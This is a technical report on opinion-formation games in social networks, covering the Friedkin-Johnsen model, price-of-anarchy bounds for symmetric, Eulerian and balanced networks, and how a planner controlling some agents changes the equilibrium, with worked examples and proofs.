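# Controlling some agents to reduce the price of anarchy in opinion games on networks

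## The opinion game and the price of anarchy

An opinion game is a mathematical model of how people in a network decide what to say in public. Each person, or agent, holds a private belief, hears what certain others say, and chooses a public statement somewhere between the two. Sociologists, economists and computer scientists use such models to study why groups agree or fail to agree, and how much they lose when they fail. The usual measure of that loss is the price of anarchy, which compares the outcome when all agents choose for themselves with the best outcome that someone directing the whole group could arrange. The two outcomes are close in some networks, but selfish choice can be many times worse in others, especially where many people listen to a few who do not listen back. In those networks, a planner may be able to improve the outcome by directing only some of the agents and letting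 the rest choose for themselves.

### From averaging to private belief

The oldest models have no private beliefs. In 1956 the social psychologist John French proposed that each person holds a numerical opinion and repeatedly replaces it with the mean of their own opinion and the opinions they hear. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed unequal weights, as a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, work through a case with three people in a line, where the middle person hears both ends and each end hears only the middle. If their opinions start at 0, 1/2 and 1, they are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 after one round and 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 after two, and the distance between the ends keeps halving as all three approach 1/2. Whatever the starting numbers, the final opinion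 is a weighted mean of them with weights 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The middle person's larger weight is what French meant by social power.

Plain averaging nearly always leads to consensus. The group converges on a single number if everyone gives some weight to their own current opinion and at least one person's opinion reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. But *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, 2012) starts from the sociologist David Krackhardt's observation that "in the real world consensus is usually not reached".

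Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, had already modelled how disagreement can persist. In their model, the conditions that shaped a person's initial opinion keep pulling the person back towards it in every later period. They wanted to show that sociologists could explain conformity and conflict with one theory. The same process produces near-agreement when initial opinions are close together and influence is strong, and lasting disagreement when initial opinions are far apart and influence is weak or very uneven.

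Later writers described that permanent pull by distinguishing two opinions. Agent i's internal opinion, s_i, is private and fixed. The expressed opinion, z_i, is what the agent says, and it changes in response to what others say. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) states the Friedkin-Johnsen model in these terms. On the line of three, the difference appears in the second round. The left-hand person has moved from 0 to 1/4, as before, but now averages the middle person's 1/2 with the internal opinion 0 instead of with 1/4, and so stays at 1/4. The expressed opinions settle after one round at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

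Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model for small and medium-size groups. Most models of opinion formation have less experimental support. This is decent evidence for the averaging rule, but it is weaker for networks of many thousands of agents, where the price of anarchy can grow large.

### Averaging as a game

Bindel and colleagues noticed that a person who averages behaves exactly like a person who is minimising a cost. Chen, Chen and Lu (2016), in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class*, write that cost in a form that allows any weights:

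$$C_i(z) = w_{ii}(s_i - z_i)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}(z_j - z_i)^2$$

The first term is the discomfort of saying something other than what one believes. The second is the discomfort of disagreeing with the people one listens to. The weight w_ij measures how strongly agent j influences agent i, and it need not equal w_ji. For example, a newsreader can influence a viewer without knowing the viewer exists. Agent i puts weight w_ii on their own internal opinion. Because the gaps are squared, doubling a gap quadruples the discomfort it causes.

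The symbol w_ii is easy to misread because its meaning varies between papers. In DeGroot's averaging, and in *Modelling the coevolution of opinion dynamics and decision making in social dilemmas* (2026), it is the weight that people give to their own current opinion. Chen and colleagues use it for the weight on the fixed internal opinion, as does the rest of this report.

To find the statement that costs agent i least, given what the others are saying, differentiate C_i with respect to z_i and set the result to zero. This gives

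$$z_i = \frac{s_i w_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j w_{ij}}{w_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}}$$

which is a weighted average of the agent's own belief and the statements the agent hears. Game theorists call this the agent's best response.

A game is any situation where each participant makes a choice and each one's cost depends on the choices of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices that no participant has a reason to abandon alone. In the opinion game, it is a set of statements that satisfies the averaging formula for every agent at once. If every w_ii is positive, there is exactly one such set, and repeated averaging leads to it from any starting point. Suppose two runs of the averaging start from different statements but have the same internal opinions. In each round, every agent mixes in the same internal opinion in both runs, so the largest gap between the runs shrinks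 by at least a constant factor and approaches zero. The agents reach the equilibrium without knowing the network or thinking strategically.

The social cost is the sum of all the agents' costs, C(z) = Σ_i C_i(z). The social optimum, written o, is the set of expressed opinions that makes this sum as small as possible. It usually differs from the equilibrium, because z_i appears in other people's costs as well as in agent i's own: everyone who listens to i pays w_ji(z_j − z_i)² for disagreeing with them. Differentiating the whole sum with respect to z_i brings those terms in:

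$$o_i = \frac{w_{ii}s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}o_j + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}o_j}{w_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}}$$

The social optimum is also an average, but in it each agent also averages in the people who listen to them. Selfish agents leave out these listeners. Economists call this neglected effect on others an externality, and it causes all of the opinion game's inefficiency. An agent with no listeners imposes no externality, so the two formulas are the same for that agent. An agent with many listeners and few people to listen to may be very far from the statement that would suit the group.

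### Three people in a line

Bindel and colleagues illustrate the loss with the line of three, with internal opinions 0, 1/2 and 1 and every weight equal to 1. The middle person is halfway between the other two and has no reason to move. Each end person, choosing selfishly, averages their internal opinion with the middle person's 1/2 and says 1/4 or 3/4. At the optimum, the end people count the middle person twice, as someone they hear and as someone who hears them, and say 1/3 and 2/3. The table compares these two outcomes with two cruder ones.

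| Outcome | Statements | Cost to each end | Cost to the middle | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone states their belief | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Everyone says 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Social optimum | 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 | 5/36 | 1/18 | 1/3 |

Selfish choice does much better here than complete candour or complete conformity. Its social cost is 3/8, which is 9/8 of the lowest possible, 1/3.

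Moving from the equilibrium to the optimum cuts the middle person's cost by more than half, from 1/8 to 1/18, but raises the cost to each end from 1/8 to 5/36. If the ends were left alone at 1/3 and 2/3, they would drift back to 1/4 and 3/4, which are still their best responses to a middle person who says 1/2. Telling everybody where the optimum lies would therefore change nothing so long as they care only about their own costs, and a planner would have to hold the ends in place.

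### Cost ratio and price of anarchy

The ratio of 9/8 is for one network with one set of internal opinions. If the internal opinions on the same line are 0, 1 and 0, the equilibrium is 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 with a social cost of 5/8, and the optimum is 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 with a social cost of 4/7. The ratio falls to 35/32, or about 1.09. If all three people have the same internal opinion, they all state it in both outcomes, the social cost is zero, and the ratio is 1 by convention.

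For a given set of internal opinions, the cost ratio of an outcome is its social cost divided by the optimal social cost. The price of anarchy of a network is the largest cost ratio that any set of internal opinions can produce on it. Adding the same number to every internal opinion leaves all the costs unchanged, and doubling every internal opinion quadruples both the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost, so neither change affects the cost ratio.

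The literature does not always distinguish the price of anarchy for given internal opinions from the worst case over all internal opinions. The idea comes from Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), the journal version of a paper from a decade earlier about users who share network links. They first called it the coordination ratio and defined it as the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum. Their game can have many equilibria, so the worst case is taken over those. The opinion game has only one equilibrium, so the worst case has to be taken over people's internal opinions instead. Bindel and colleagues use "price of anarchy" in both senses.

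For the line of three the price of anarchy is exactly 9/8, since Bindel and colleagues proved that no network where influence is mutual and equal can exceed that figure. There is no such limit when influence runs one way. Even then, a high price of anarchy means only that the cost ratio is high for some beliefs, not for all of them. If a celebrity and the followers share the same private belief, for example, the followers incur no cost and the ratio is 1, even in a network whose price of anarchy is enormous. Someone who knows the beliefs in a particular group will therefore care about the cost ratio, while someone who must decide whom to direct before learning the beliefs, or who wants one arrangement to serve for many topics, needs a bound on the price of anarchy. These two aims can call for directing different agents.

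### What the social cost measures

The social cost adds up people's discomfort from disagreeing with those they listen to and from misstating their own beliefs, regardless of which opinions are true. Suppose the correct answer in the line of three is 0, so that the left-hand person is right. This person says 1/4 at equilibrium and 1/3 at the social optimum, which is further from the truth. The right-hand person, who is entirely wrong, moves a little closer to the truth. A group whose members all believe the same falsehood has a social cost of zero. Someone who wants a group to be well informed, or who values open dissent for its own sake, could reasonably prefer an outcome with a higher social cost.

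Multiplying all of one agent's weights by ten, including w_ii, does not change the opinion it states, because the ten cancels in the averaging formula, but its discomfort then counts ten times as much in the social cost. Observing how people average can therefore reveal only their relative weights, not how much each person's discomfort should count against another's. Authors settle this by convention. Bindel and colleagues mostly set every w_ii to 1, while Proskurnikov and Tempo, who give the same game in different notation, scale each agent's weights to sum to 1. On the line of three, with beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, the second convention leaves the equilibrium at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 but moves the optimum to 5/16, 1/2 and 11/16, and the cost ratio drops from 9/8 to 16/15. People behave identically under both conventions, but the measured loss is roughly half as big under the second. Any figure for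 the price of anarchy therefore depends on a judgement about how much each person's discomfort counts.

Representing an opinion as a single number also leaves out a good deal. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) criticizes models in this family for omitting the reasoning, memory and meaning through which people form and state a view. The simplification is useful for studying the price of anarchy, though, because the equilibrium and the optimum are then both solutions of linear equations, which anyone can check.

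### A planner who moves first

Chen and colleagues close their paper by suggesting that Stackelberg strategies might improve the price of anarchy. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a move and the others respond after seeing it. In the opinion game, the leader is a planner who chooses a set of agents, the controlled set S, and fixes what each of them will say. The remaining agents stay selfish. They average what they hear as before, including the fixed statements, and settle into an equilibrium among themselves. The planner may control at most k agents, where k is the budget.

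To the other agents, a controlled agent looks just like a stubborn one, whose statement never changes. The two differ in how their costs are counted. The planner picks the controlled agent's statement, but the agent still has an internal opinion and disagrees with others, so the social cost includes the agent's own discomfort. Without that rule, a planner could make the total look better by shifting cost onto the controlled agents.

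With no budget the result is the ordinary equilibrium, and with a budget large enough to control everyone it is the social optimum. A much smaller budget is often enough to reach the optimum. On the line of three, the planner only needs to fix the ends at 1/3 and 2/3, since the middle person then says 1/2 without being controlled. The planner favours no position and wants only to reduce the total discomfort. Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on choosing k people to control so as to maximise the sum of everyone's opinions, where the planner favours one side.

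The planner has to decide which agents to control and what they should say, and needs to know how many it takes to keep the loss within a fixed bound. Chen and colleagues discuss these questions in a few paragraphs. They sketch one natural strategy, finding the agents whose influence on others is disproportionate to the influence they receive and having them state their socially optimal opinions. They also give an example where the number of agents to control must grow with the size of the network. They leave the rest as future work, but the cost function and the averaging formula are simple enough that direct calculation can go a good deal further.

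## Why one-way influence makes selfish opinions costly

Bindel and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is at most 9/8 in networks of mutual, equal influence, so a planner can improve little there. Someone with many listeners in such a network also listens to all of them, and so has a selfish reason to move towards them. When influence runs one way, a speaker may listen to nobody and have no such reason to move, so the loss has no upper limit.

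### When influence is mutual

Suppose that w_ij = w_ji for every pair and, for the moment, that everyone puts weight 1 on their own belief. The total cost of disagreement is then a quadratic expression zᵀAz, where A is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. Its entry for the pair i, j is −2w_ij, and its diagonal entry for agent i is twice the total weight on i's links. The social cost becomes

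$$C(z) = z^T A z + \|z - s\|^2$$

where the last term is the sum of the squared gaps between statements and beliefs. Setting the derivatives to zero gives (A + I)o = s at the optimum, with I the identity matrix, and (½A + I)z = s at the equilibrium. The one half is the externality again: the social cost counts each link twice, once for the person at each end, while a selfish agent counts it once.

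For certain beliefs both equations are easy to solve. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of opinions v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue. On the line of three from the previous section, −1, 0, 1 is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, and −1, 2, −1 is one with eigenvalue 6. If the beliefs form such a pattern, with squares that add up to 1, then people's statements in both outcomes are the same pattern shrunk by some factor t, at a social cost of λt² + (1 − t)². The optimum has t = 1/(1 + λ) and costs λ/(1 + λ). The equilibrium has t = 2/(2 + λ) and costs (λ² + 4λ)/(λ + 2)². Dividing the second cost by the first gives

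$$\varphi(\lambda) = \frac{(\lambda+4)(\lambda+1)}{(\lambda+2)^2} = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{(\lambda+2)^2}$$

which is largest at λ = 2, where it equals 9/8. When links are weak and λ is near 0, people say roughly what they believe in both outcomes. When links are very strong, people nearly agree in both. Selfishness does its modest damage in between.

Any set of beliefs is a sum of these patterns, because a symmetric matrix has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Since the patterns are perpendicular, each social cost is a sum of separate contributions, one per pattern. A ratio of two such sums cannot exceed the largest ratio for any single pattern. The pattern in which everybody agrees has eigenvalue 0 and zero social cost in both outcomes, so it drops out, which completes the proof. The same decomposition explains two figures from the line of three. The beliefs 0, 1/2, 1 are a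 constant plus a multiple of the first pattern, which gives φ(2) = 9/8, and the beliefs 0, 1, 0 are a constant plus a multiple of the second, which gives φ(6) = 35/32.

The limit of 9/8 still holds when people put unequal weights on their own beliefs, because rescaling the variables reduces that case to the one above. Any network, not just the line of three, can reach this limit if its links have the right weights. Multiplying all the link weights by a suitable number makes one of the network's eigenvalues exactly 2, and some set of beliefs then produces 9/8.

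Bindel and colleagues also give a cruder argument, which yields an upper bound of only 2 but shows clearly why mutual influence matters. When influence is mutual, the selfish equilibrium minimises ½zᵀAz + ‖z − s‖², a function that counts each disagreement once. This function is always between half the social cost and the full social cost, so the equilibrium has at most twice the optimal social cost. With one-way links, the equilibrium does not minimise this function, so the argument fails.

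The limit on the price of anarchy changes little when the cost of disagreement isn't quadratic. *Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala, 2013) shows that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any smooth convex cost, as long as influence is mutual. It is about 1.19 when the cost grows as the gap between opinions to the power 1.5, and about 1.08 for the fourth power. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) extends these bounds to people with linked opinions on several topics, and proves that no convex, differentiable cost brings the price of anarchy below about 1.06. These results are all for symmetric games, because asymmetry can make the price of anarchy unbounded even in the basic model.

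### One speaker and many listeners

The simplest bad case is a star. The agent at the centre believes 1 and listens to nobody, so it says 1. The other n − 1 agents, the leaves, believe 0 and listen only to the centre. All weights are 1, so each leaf averages its belief with the centre's opinion and says 1/2. Each leaf incurs a cost of 1/4 for misstating its belief and 1/4 for disagreeing with the centre, so the social cost is (n − 1)/2.

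For the optimum, suppose the centre says c. The leaves have no listeners, so their selfish choice is also the best one for the group: each says c/2, at a cost of c²/2. The centre pays (1 − c)². The total,

$$(1-c)^2 + \frac{(n-1)c^2}{2}$$

is smallest at c = 2/(n + 1), where it equals (n − 1)/(n + 1). The cost ratio is therefore (n + 1)/2. With 100 leaves the equilibrium costs 50 and the optimum about 0.98, which makes selfish choice 51 times as costly. Nearly all of what remains at the optimum falls on the centre, whose discomfort rises from 0 to 0.96 while the leaves' combined discomfort drops from 50 to 0.02.

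No other beliefs give this network a higher ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. If the leaves' beliefs differ, their spread adds the same amount to both costs, which lowers the ratio. The price of anarchy of the star is therefore exactly (n + 1)/2, which grows without limit with the number of leaves.

When Bindel and colleagues let the centre listen to one leaf, the centre says 2/3, the leaves say 1/3, and the social cost falls from (n − 1)/2 to 2n/9. With 100 leaves, that is a drop from 50 to about 22. The cost still grows linearly with the number of leaves because the centre ignores all the other leaves.

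The loss also depends on how much weight the centre puts on its own belief. If this weight is W instead of 1, the centre behaves the same way, since it has nobody else to listen to, but the cost ratio becomes 1 + (n − 1)/(2W). With 100 leaves and W = 200, the ratio is only 1.25. With a single leaf, the ratio grows without bound as W approaches 0, so even two people can have an unbounded price of anarchy. Bindel and colleagues call the two-person case a pathology and set every w_ii to 1 in directed networks to avoid it. The ratio is large in this case because a centre that hardly minds misstating its belief could remove most of the leaf's cost at little cost to itself, but has no incentive to do so.

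An agent with a small audience can still cause a large loss, as Bindel and colleagues show with a tree. Each agent listens to one agent in the layer above and has 2^k listeners in the layer below, with all weights equal to 1. The root believes 1 and everyone else believes 0. At equilibrium, the root says 1, the next layer says 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. An agent i layers below the root says 2^(−i), which differs by 2^(−i) from both their own belief and the opinion of the agent above, so their cost is 2·2^(−2i). There are 2^(ik) such agents, so the layer's total cost is 2·2^((k−2)i). The optimal total cost is at most 1, because everyone, including the root, could say 0.

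| Listeners per agent | Cost of layer i | Growth of the cost ratio with n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (k = 1) | 2 · 2^(−i) | none; it stays below 4 |
| 4 (k = 2) | 2 | log n |
| 8 (k = 3) | 2 · 2^i | n^(1/3) |
| 16 (k = 4) | 2 · 4^i | n^(1/2) |

Each layer halves the opinion it passes on, which quarters the squared gaps. If every agent has four or more listeners, the total cost therefore grows without bound as layers are added. When each agent has 2^k listeners and k is above 2, the cost ratio grows as n^((k−2)/k). With eight listeners each and six layers below the root, the tree has about 300,000 agents, and the equilibrium costs 252 times as much as everyone saying 0, even though no agent has a large audience.

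### When everyone has as many listeners as people to listen to

In all these examples, some agents influence others far more than others influence them. We can exclude such agents by requiring that each agent listen to exactly as many people as listen to that agent, with all weights equal to 1. Such a network is called Eulerian because, if it is connected, one can travel along every link exactly once and return to the start. Bindel and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in an Eulerian network is at most Δ + 1, where Δ is the largest number of people any agent listens to.

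Their proof rests on an identity. On an Eulerian network, the cost of the equilibrium equals the lowest value, over all possible statements, of the social cost plus an extra penalty:

$$\sum_i \Big( \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji}(z_i - z_j) \Big)^2$$

The bracketed expression is the sum of agent i's gaps to their listeners. The square of a sum of d numbers is at most d times the sum of their squares, so the penalty is at most Δ times the total cost of disagreement. The penalised cost at the social optimum is therefore at most (Δ + 1)C(o), and the equilibrium cost cannot exceed this bound.

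On a directed cycle, where each agent listens only to the next one round, the price of anarchy is at most 2, and Bindel and colleagues showed that it approaches 2 as the cycle grows. Suppose beliefs rise by a small step δ from each agent to the next round half of a very long cycle, and fall by the same step round the other half. At the optimum, each agent takes into account both the agent ahead and the agent behind, whose pulls cancel. Away from the two turning points, agents therefore state almost exactly what they believe, and each has a cost of δ² for disagreeing with the agent ahead. Selfish agents respond only to the agent ahead, so each shifts its statement until it is as far from its own belief as from the next agent's statement. Each then has a cost of δ² for misstating its belief and another δ² for disagreeing with the agent ahead. The disagreement is as large as at the optimum because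 neighbouring agents have shifted by the same amount.

Bindel and colleagues left open whether any Eulerian network has a price of anarchy above 2. The same reasoning shows that some do. Suppose each agent on the long ring listens to the next two agents instead of one. At the optimum, each agent's cost is now δ² + 4δ² = 5δ². A selfish agent shifts its opinion forward by δ + 2δ = 3δ, which adds 9δ² to its cost, so the cost ratio approaches 14/5, or 2.8. With only 100 agents whose beliefs follow one cosine wave round the ring, the ratio is already about 2.7. If each agent listens to the agents ten and eleven places ahead, the ratio approaches 662/221, just under 3. In general, listening to Δ consecutive agents far enough ahead brings the ratio as close as one likes to Δ + 1, so the published bound is the best possible.

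This kind of loss needs beliefs that can vary gradually along many links. In a compact network they cannot, and Bindel and colleagues have a sharper bound for that case:

$$\frac{\beta + \beta\lambda_2}{1 + \beta\lambda_2}, \qquad \beta = \Delta + 1$$

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of A, now with w_ij + w_ji in place of 2w_ij. It is larger in better-connected networks. On a ring of five agents who each listen to the next two, λ₂ is 5 and the bound is 9/8, the same as under mutual influence.

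### The balance condition

Few real networks are exactly Eulerian. Chen and colleagues replaced the requirement with an inequality that allows any weights. For some ε > 0, every agent i must satisfy

$$(1+\varepsilon) \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ji} \;\le\; w_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

The sum on the left, R_i, is the influence that agent i exerts on others. The right-hand side, T_i, is the total weight that agent i puts on their own belief and on other people. This inequality is the balance condition, and an agent who fails it for the chosen ε is a violating agent. Chen and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if every agent meets the condition, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/ε, which is 2 when ε = 1 and 11 when ε = 1/10.

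The proof uses a method called local smoothness, from Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, which concerns players who divide their use among shared resources. Bhawalkar and colleagues brought it to opinion games. One looks for constants a and b, with b below 1, such that for every set of statements z

$$\sum_i \left[ C_i(z) + (o_i - z_i)\frac{\partial C_i}{\partial z_i}(z) \right] \;\le\; a\,C(o) + b\,C(z)$$

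At an equilibrium every derivative is zero, so the left-hand side reduces to C(z), and rearranging gives C(z) ≤ C(o)·a/(1 − b). The method therefore bounds C(z) using an inequality about squares, without solving for the equilibrium.

For the opinion game, the first step is to rewrite the term in brackets. Expanding the squares shows that it equals

$$w_{ii}(o_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}(o_i - z_j)^2 - T_i (o_i - z_i)^2$$

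The first two terms are the cost agent i would have after switching to the optimal statement o_i while everyone else stayed put. The last term is negative, and the proof depends on it. At an equilibrium, its size is the amount by which the switch would raise agent i's cost.

Next, the gap o_i − z_j mixes one person's optimal statement with another's actual one, so the proof splits it into (o_i − o_j) + (o_j − z_j). For any two numbers x and y, (x + y)² ≤ (1 + 1/ε)x² + (1 + ε)y², because the right side minus the left is a perfect square, (x/√ε − y√ε)². Hence

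$$w_{ij}(o_i - z_j)^2 \le \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) w_{ij}(o_i - o_j)^2 + (1+\varepsilon)\, w_{ij}(o_j - z_j)^2$$

The first term on the right is part of the optimal cost, multiplied by 1 + 1/ε. The second is the harm to listener i from speaker j deviating from j's optimal statement.

When we sum the damage over all agents and group it by speaker, agent j accounts for (1 + ε)R_j(o_j − z_j)². The first step left a saving of T_j(o_j − z_j)² for the same agent. The balance condition requires the saving to be at least as large as the damage, so together they add at most zero for every agent. The remaining terms are the cost of misstated beliefs at the optimum plus 1 + 1/ε times the cost of disagreement at the optimum, which total at most (1 + 1/ε)C(o). So a = 1 + 1/ε and b = 0, which proves the theorem. If an agent's statement already equals o_j, both the damage and the saving are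 zero, so the proof doesn't need the balance condition for that agent.

The earlier bounds follow from the theorem. On a directed cycle with unit weights, each agent exerts influence 1 and has total weight 2, so ε = 1 and the limit is 2. On an Eulerian network, an agent who listens to d others exerts influence d and has total weight d + 1, so the condition holds with ε = 1/Δ and the limit is Δ + 1.

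The formula is the best possible without further assumptions, as a variant of the long ring shows. Suppose each agent puts weight 1 on the next person and weight ε on their own belief, so that the balance condition holds with equality. If beliefs change by δ from one agent to the next, each agent's cost at the optimum is again about δ². A selfish agent expresses an opinion δ/ε ahead of their belief, which adds ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to their cost, so the cost ratio approaches 1 + 1/ε as the ring grows. The bound is therefore exact for every ε, even though all agents on the ring are equally influential.

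### Where the condition falls short and where it overshoots

Theorem 2 requires every agent to meet the balance condition, and Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that even a few exceptions matter. In their random tree, each agent has one or two listeners and few agents violate the condition, yet the cost ratio is of order log n.

To see the growth in an example, suppose each agent puts weight 1 on the agent above and weight 0.1 on their own belief. An agent with one listener exerts influence 1 and has total weight 1.1, which meets the condition with ε = 0.1. Each agent also gets a second listener with probability 0.21. Agents with two listeners exert influence 2 but still have total weight 1.1, so they violate the condition. The root also violates it, because it has nobody above it to listen to.

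Suppose the root believes 1 and everyone else believes 0. Each agent below the root says 10/11 of what they hear, so the squared gaps shrink by a factor of 1.21 from one layer to the next. The average number of agents per layer grows by the same factor, so every layer has the same average cost, 0.11. The optimum costs at most 0.1, which is the cost when the root says 0. Each layer therefore adds at least 1.1 to the cost ratio, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. The ratio is about 30 with a thousand agents and about 70 with a million.

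Lowering the weight on agents' own beliefs from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the share of agents with a second listener to about 2 per cent, but the ratio still grows without limit. If every agent below the root had only one listener, the root would do limited damage, because each layer would add less to the social cost than the one above. Second listeners keep the cost of the root's opinion high in every layer, which directly affects how many agents a planner must control.

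The condition is sufficient for a small loss but far from necessary, because in some networks the loss is small even though only a small ε works. In a star with 100 leaves, where influence is mutual and all weights are 1, the centre exerts influence 100 and has total weight 101. The largest ε that works is therefore 1/100, and Theorem 2 gives a limit of 101, but the true price of anarchy is 9/8. It cannot be higher because influence is mutual, and it is not lower because the pattern in which two leaves believe 1 and −1 and everyone else believes 0 has eigenvalue 2.

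The bound becomes loose when the proof splits the gap o_i − z_j, because that step ignores that j may also be listening to i. Bhawalkar and colleagues handle the two directions of a mutual link together. Let x = z_i − z_j and y = o_i − o_j. With squared costs, the two agents' terms for a link of weight w combine into 2wxy, and xy is at most ¾y² + ⅓x². Now let u = z_i − s_i and v = o_i − s_i. Each agent's own-belief term is w_ii(2uv − u²), and 2uv − u² is at most ¾v² + ⅓u². The constants are thus a = 3/4 and b = 1/3, and a/(1 − b) is 9/8. Local smoothness therefore exactly reproduces the eigenvalue result when the proof uses mutual influence.

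In many networks, some links are mutual and others are not. For fixed networks, *Agent-based Modeling*, from September 2026, still cites the 9/8 limit, the unbounded directed case and the bound for balanced networks as the known results, so there still seems to be no general theorem for these mixed networks. Someone who knows all the weights can compute the price of anarchy without one. Bindel and colleagues show that the equilibrium cost and the optimal cost are both quadratic in the beliefs, sᵀCs and sᵀBs, where the matrices C and B depend only on the network. The price of anarchy is the largest number ρ for which Cs = ρBs has a solution other than complete agreement, and standard software quickly finds both ρ and the beliefs that produce it. That calculation gives one number for the whole network, whereas the balance condition tests each agent separately, and the agents who fail it are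 the obvious first candidates for a planner to control.

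## How controlled agents change what the others say

After the planner fixes the statements of the controlled agents S, the remaining agents U reach an equilibrium among themselves. Their statements and the fixed ones together form the induced equilibrium. The planner can influence U only through what the agents in S say.

### A smaller opinion game

To an uncontrolled agent, a controlled neighbour's statement works just like a private belief, since it is a number that pulls on the agent and never changes. Merging the two pulls gives agent i a new internal opinion and a new weight on it:

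$$w'_{ii} = w_{ii} + \sum_{j \in S} w_{ij}, \qquad s'_i = \frac{w_{ii}s_i + \sum_{j \in S} w_{ij}z_j}{w'_{ii}}$$

With these changes, the uncontrolled agents play an ordinary opinion game among themselves. For example, in the line of three with beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1, the planner might hold the left-hand person at 1/3, their socially optimal statement. The middle person believes 1/2 and hears 1/3 from the left, which has the same effect as believing 5/12 with weight 2. The averaging formulas then give statements of 8/15 for the middle person and 23/30 for the right-hand person.

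For larger networks it helps to write all the averaging formulas at once. Let P_UU be the matrix of shares w_ij/T_i that uncontrolled agents put on each other, where T_i is again agent i's total weight. Let P_US hold the shares that they put on controlled agents, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the shares w_ii/T_i that they put on their own beliefs. The equilibrium satisfies z_U = P_UU z_U + P_US z_S + D s_U, and therefore

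$$z_U = (I - P_{UU})^{-1}\,(P_{US}\,z_S + D\,s_U)$$

The uncontrolled agents respond linearly, so moving a controlled statement by 0.2 moves their statements twice as far as moving it by 0.1, whatever their internal opinions. The controlled agents' internal opinions do not appear in the formula, although they still count in the social cost.

### The end points of a random walk

The inverse matrix can be interpreted using a random walk that starts at an uncontrolled agent i. From any uncontrolled agent j, the walk either stops, with probability w_jj/T_j, or moves to someone j listens to, with probability equal to that person's share of j's weight. It always stops when it reaches a controlled agent. If the walk stops at an uncontrolled agent, its value is that agent's internal opinion. If it stops at a controlled agent, its value is the statement that the planner fixed. Agent i's equilibrium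 opinion is the expected value of the walk. This follows from considering the first step, since the expected value for i must be the weighted average of i's own internal opinion and the expected values for the people i listens to, which is the best-response formula.

Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas (2013), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks*, use this method to compute the effect of a promotion campaign. They attach to each agent an extra node that holds the agent's internal opinion and serves as an end point, which the walk cannot leave. They treat the controlled agents as end points too. Chen and Lu (2018), in *Playing Stackelberg Opinion Optimization with Randomized Algorithms for Combinatorial Strategies*, describe the same computation. The inverse matrix equals I + P_UU + P_UU² + …, and its (i, j) entry is the expected number of visits to j by a walk from i. Multiplying by P_US and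 D gives the probability that the walk stops at each end point.

On the line of three with the left-hand person under control, a walk from the middle ends at that person with probability 2/5, at the middle person's own belief with probability 2/5, and at the right-hand person's belief with probability 1/5. The middle person therefore says 2/5 · 1/3 + 2/5 · 1/2 + 1/5 · 1 = 8/15, as before. The same probabilities measure how much a change in each value affects what the middle person says. Raising what the left-hand person says from 1/4 to 1/3, a shift of 1/12, raises what the middle person says by 2/5 of that, or 1/30.

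Control can also block influence. In the tree with eight listeners per agent and six layers below the root, each walk goes upwards, and the root's opinion affects an agent only through walks from that agent that reach the root. Suppose the planner holds one of the root's eight listeners at 0. Every walk from below that agent now stops there or earlier, so every agent in the branch expresses opinion 0. The controlled agent's cost rises from 1/2 to 1, but the cost of every agent below it falls to 0, and the social cost falls from 252 to 221.5. Holding the root itself at 0 reduces the social cost to 1.

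An uncontrolled agent's opinion is a weighted average of controlled statements and uncontrolled beliefs, so the planner cannot push anyone outside the range of these numbers. Raising a controlled statement either raises the other agents' opinions or leaves them unchanged. This suits the campaign organiser studied by Gionis and colleagues, who sets the chosen agents to 1, the most favourable opinion, to make the total as high as possible. In *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization* (Rastgoftar, 2025), stubborn agents similarly lead the rest towards a target opinion. A planner who wants a low social cost has no single direction that always helps, because raising one agent's statement may bring it closer to some people's opinions and further from others'.

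Chen and Lu consider a milder kind of control, which changes an agent's internal opinion but leaves the agent free to respond to others. In terms of the walk, this changes the number at one end point but still lets walks pass through the agent, whereas fixing the agent's expressed opinion stops every walk that reaches the agent.

When influence is mutual, opinions can also be treated as voltages in an electrical circuit, as Ghaderi and Srikant (2012) show in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*. Each link is a wire that conducts in proportion to its weight, and a fully stubborn agent is a battery that holds its voltage whatever current flows. If people in a line put no weight on their own beliefs and the planner holds the ends at 0 and 1, the opinions in between rise in equal steps, like the voltage along a uniform wire. The analogy fails for one-way influence because a wire conducts equally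 well in both directions.

### One equilibrium, and how fast the agents reach it

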